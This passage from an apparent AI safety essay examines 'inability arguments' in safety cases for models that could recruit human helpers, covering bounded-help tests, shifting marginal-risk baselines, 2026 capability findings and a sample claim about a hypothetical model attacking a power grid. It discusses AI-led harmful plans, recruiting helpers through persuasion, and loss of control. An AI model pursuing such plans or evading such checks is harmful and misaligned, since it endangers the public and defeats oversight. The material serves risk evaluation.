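1. The evaluator fixes the help in advance, including the number of helpers and their skills, time, money and access.
2. With this help, the AI fails at the plan or at good proxies for it.
3. It still fails with somewhat more help, or at an easier version of the plan.
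4. The tests brought out the best that the AI and its helpers could do.

An obvious objection is that the limit on help is arbitrary and that performance might jump just beyond it. In the simulation of the Cairo lamp experiment, a page of notes made the model far more productive, so an AI that fails with three helpers might succeed with the same helpers and a page of good notes.

Evaluators can partly test whether an inability argument survives once helpers are allowed by varying the amount of help and recording how many steps each attempt completes. Hong and colleagues found that people using AI got through more steps but were hardly more likely to finish. If an AI completes two of ten steps with three helpers and three steps with six, a little more help probably won't produce a sudden jump. If it goes from two steps to nine, the margin is too small to support the inability claim.

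Showing that failure is nearly certain takes many attempts. If none of 30 teams succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is still about 10%, and lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 teams, all failing. Simulated helpers would make that many trials affordable, but evaluators would need some real teams to check that the simulation is realistic.

The helpers may also do all the work. If ten novices worked independently without AI, each succeeding at the rate of the internet group in the laboratory trial, there would be about a 49% chance that at least one completed the central tasks. An evaluator who gave an AI ten such helpers might credit it with success even if it contributed nothing. A fair test therefore needs a comparison group of helpers without the AI. If that group also succeeds, the bounded-help argument fails, and the developer can argue only about how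 much the AI adds.

### No more than the helpers could do already

A marginal argument makes that comparison its central claim:

1. A given group of helpers with existing tools succeeds at a certain rate.
2. The same helpers with the AI succeed at nearly the same rate.
3. An increase that small is acceptable.

The natural test is a randomised trial like the laboratory one, but with an AI that can take the lead. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) found very few experiments that measure harmful uplift and calls for more.

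This argument is often reasonable, since the drawbacks of withholding a model are not worth accepting if doing so would leave the world no safer. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applied this reasoning to models that anyone can download, and noted that a developer could compare an open release with a more restricted one as well as with the present situation.

However, the argument measures only added risk. *Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post, illustrates the problem with a biological laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. If ten equally careless laboratories are already open, the monthly risk is about 9.6%, and an eleventh raises it to 10.5%. The new laboratory adds less than a percentage point, but nobody would call the result safe.

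The choice of baseline can also decide the outcome. Suppose three helpers with a new model succeed at a dangerous plan 12% of the time.

| Baseline | Helpers' success with the baseline | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 2% | 10 points |
| The developer's previous model | 11% | 1 point |
| A competitor's current model | 12% | Nothing |

If a developer accepts any release that raises the rate by no more than one percentage point over its previous model, ten releases could take the rate from 2% to 12% and all pass. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that shifting baselines could let total risk rise undetected across the industry.

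Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. A company that considers relative risk might weaken its safeguards because a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI says it would do this only if overall risk did not meaningfully increase, and that it would stay more protective than the rival. But a company may not know how capable a rival's model is or what safeguards it has. Williams and colleagues also point out that two models with different strengths can do more harm together than either could alone, so a model that adds no risk by itself may add some when helpers combine it with another.

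Freezing the baseline solves part of the problem. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline stays the same however many models come out. The developer should also report the helpers' total success rate, because a rise from 40% to 41% calls for a different response from a rise from 0% to 1%, even if neither rise is the developer's fault.

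For plans that an AI starts, there may be no suitable baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without AI and then what AI adds, but notes that loss of control works differently because it has no such starting point. Without the AI, the allies would have nobody to help. The developer could instead compare the model with another AI already available to the same people, but this brings back the problem of a moving baseline and wouldn't show the public whether either AI is safe.

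### What the strongest models of 2026 still allow

Whether an inability argument survives once helpers are allowed depends on the kind of harm, because recent models are far ahead of most people in some areas and still short of experts in others.

| Harm | Evidence about the strongest models | What remains of the inability argument |
|---|---|---|
| Major cyberattacks | OpenAI places Astra at its Critical level | At most a marginal argument with a recent baseline |
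| Known chemical or biological weapons | Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help people with basic training | At most a marginal argument with a recent baseline |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Mythos 5.1 probably can't replace rare experts | A bottleneck argument, unless a helper is such an expert |
| Fully automated AI research | Mythos 5.1 is well below Anthropic's researchers | A bottleneck argument, for helpers without such expertise |
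| Other plans led by an AI with a few ordinary helpers | Mostly harmless trials, such as the lamps in Cairo | A bounded-help argument, once somebody runs the tests |

The example in the cyber template is out of date for these models. A non-expert with a model like Astra is well past the level of an apprentice. Helpers hardly affect this conclusion, since the AI already has the skill that ordinary helpers lack.

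The finding on AI research is somewhat better supported than the one on novel weapons, because METR's external testing was consistent with it. But the finding offers no assurance about what the model could do alongside researchers who already have the missing skills.

Persuasion is a worrying gap in inability arguments, because an AI that can recruit people can exceed any limit the evaluator sets on helpers. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 trained only to be helpful on running influence campaigns, and it scored within the range associated with the company's "Tier 2" for harmful manipulation. Anthropic calls the result inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy and the targets were simulated. A developer could hardly use this result to claim that the model cannot recruit more helpers.

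Inability arguments that allow for helpers are easier to make about less capable models. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons. It also argued that Sonnet 5 did not reach the threshold for automated AI research because the model scored below Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. Comparing models this way could save a lot of testing, because if a stronger model fails with three helpers, a model that is weaker in every relevant ability should fail with the same three. Those abilities would have to include directing people, since a model can be worse at biology but better at giving instructions.

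### Where inability ends and safeguards begin

Many reasons for thinking an AI is safe depend on how other people would act. Perhaps nobody would volunteer to help, a courier would call the police, or a bank would freeze the account. These may be excellent reasons, but they don't show that the AI lacks the ability to carry out the plan. *Safety case template for frontier AI* uses a separate term, control, for an AI that cannot cause the harm given existing safeguards, and Stix and colleagues likewise distinguish capabilities from affordances.

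A developer's argument is about inability if the AI would still fail with the safeguards removed and the helpers named in the claim doing what it asks. If the AI might then succeed, the developer is relying on people to refuse or on somebody to stop those who would help.

Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, have identical weights, so any inability claim that is true of one must be true of the other. Fable 5.1 has stricter safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If it is safer to give to the public, that is only because of those safeguards.

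A bounded-help claim sits partly on each side of this line. "The AI fails with three helpers" is a claim about inability, but a developer who concludes that the AI is safe must also believe that it won't get more than three. Let h be the chance that real help exceeds the tested amount, p the highest chance of success within that amount, and r the chance of success beyond it. The chance that an attempt succeeds is then at most

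(1 − h) × p + h × r

If p is 1%, h is 5% and r is 50%, the total is about 3.5%, most of it from cases that the tests did not cover. Halving p would reduce the total by about half a percentage point, and halving h would reduce it by more than one. In this example, the developer would gain more from learning about possible helpers, or from making large groups easier to catch, than from further tests of the AI.

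Keeping the arguments separate also helps when circumstances change. New training can quickly invalidate an inability argument but may leave people as unwilling to help as before. Widespread public sympathy for an AI would make people more willing to help it without changing its abilities. For a model that anyone can download, only the inability argument and facts about the outside world remain, because users can remove the developer's safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

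### A sample claim

The claim below is about a hypothetical model, M, which is much weaker than the leading models of 2026 and runs only on its developer's servers. "Severe harm" has the same meaning as in OpenAI's main policy.

> With its safeguards removed, M has less than a 1% chance of causing severe harm through an attack on an electricity grid within 90 days, even if up to three adults knowingly help it. The helpers have ordinary computer skills and no special access to the grid. Each works up to 20 hours a week. Together they can spend $50,000, including on workers who do not know the purpose, and they can use any other AI that was publicly available on the test date.

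The sentence about other AI systems is essential. If M can't break into a control system but a helper can rent a model that does it for him, M does not need the skill. A claim that ignored this would be true of M alone but misleading about what M could bring about. The claim could therefore only hold if the public versions of stronger models reliably refused such work, so it would partly depend on other companies' safeguards.

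The test focuses on the hardest step, gaining control of a realistic copy of a grid's control system. Evaluators first train M on similar tasks to bring out its abilities, then run 300 attempts with simulated helpers and 30 with real teams of three. M leads half the attempts in each group, and the helpers lead the rest. If every attempt fails, the simulated runs put the 95% upper limit on the success rate at about 1%, provided the simulated helpers are as useful as real ones. The attempts with real teams test that assumption by showing whether people get further than the simulation predicted. Separate teams attempt the task without M to show whether helpers could succeed on their own.

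To add a safety margin, the evaluators repeat some attempts with six helpers, $100,000 and a page of advice from a grid engineer. They repeat others on a system with several known flaws. If any of these attempts succeeds, the developer has to lower the number of helpers in the claim or withdraw the claim.

A claim like this also needs an expiry date and a list of events that would void it sooner. Established engineering fields can often leave a safety case alone until the design changes, but Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that an AI model can change without notice, sometimes outside the control of the organisation using it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise proposes explicit triggers for repeating an evaluation, since a comparison at release does not settle what people may do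 with a model later. For M, the claim would lapse after six months, or as soon as any of these things happened:

- The developer retrained M or gave it better tools or more computing power than it had in the test.
- Somebody stole or published M's weights, which would let others train it further.
- Another AI that could do the hardest step became available to the public.
- Somebody found a route to the harm that avoided the step.
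- There was credible evidence that M had more than three knowing helpers, or one who worked for a grid operator.

Once the claim lapsed, the developer would have to repeat the test, rely openly on safeguards or withdraw M. *Safety case template for frontier AI* calls for a written emergency procedure for taking a model offline, but says developers have strong incentives not to use it. Before release, the developer should therefore agree with an outside body on who decides whether one of these events has happened.
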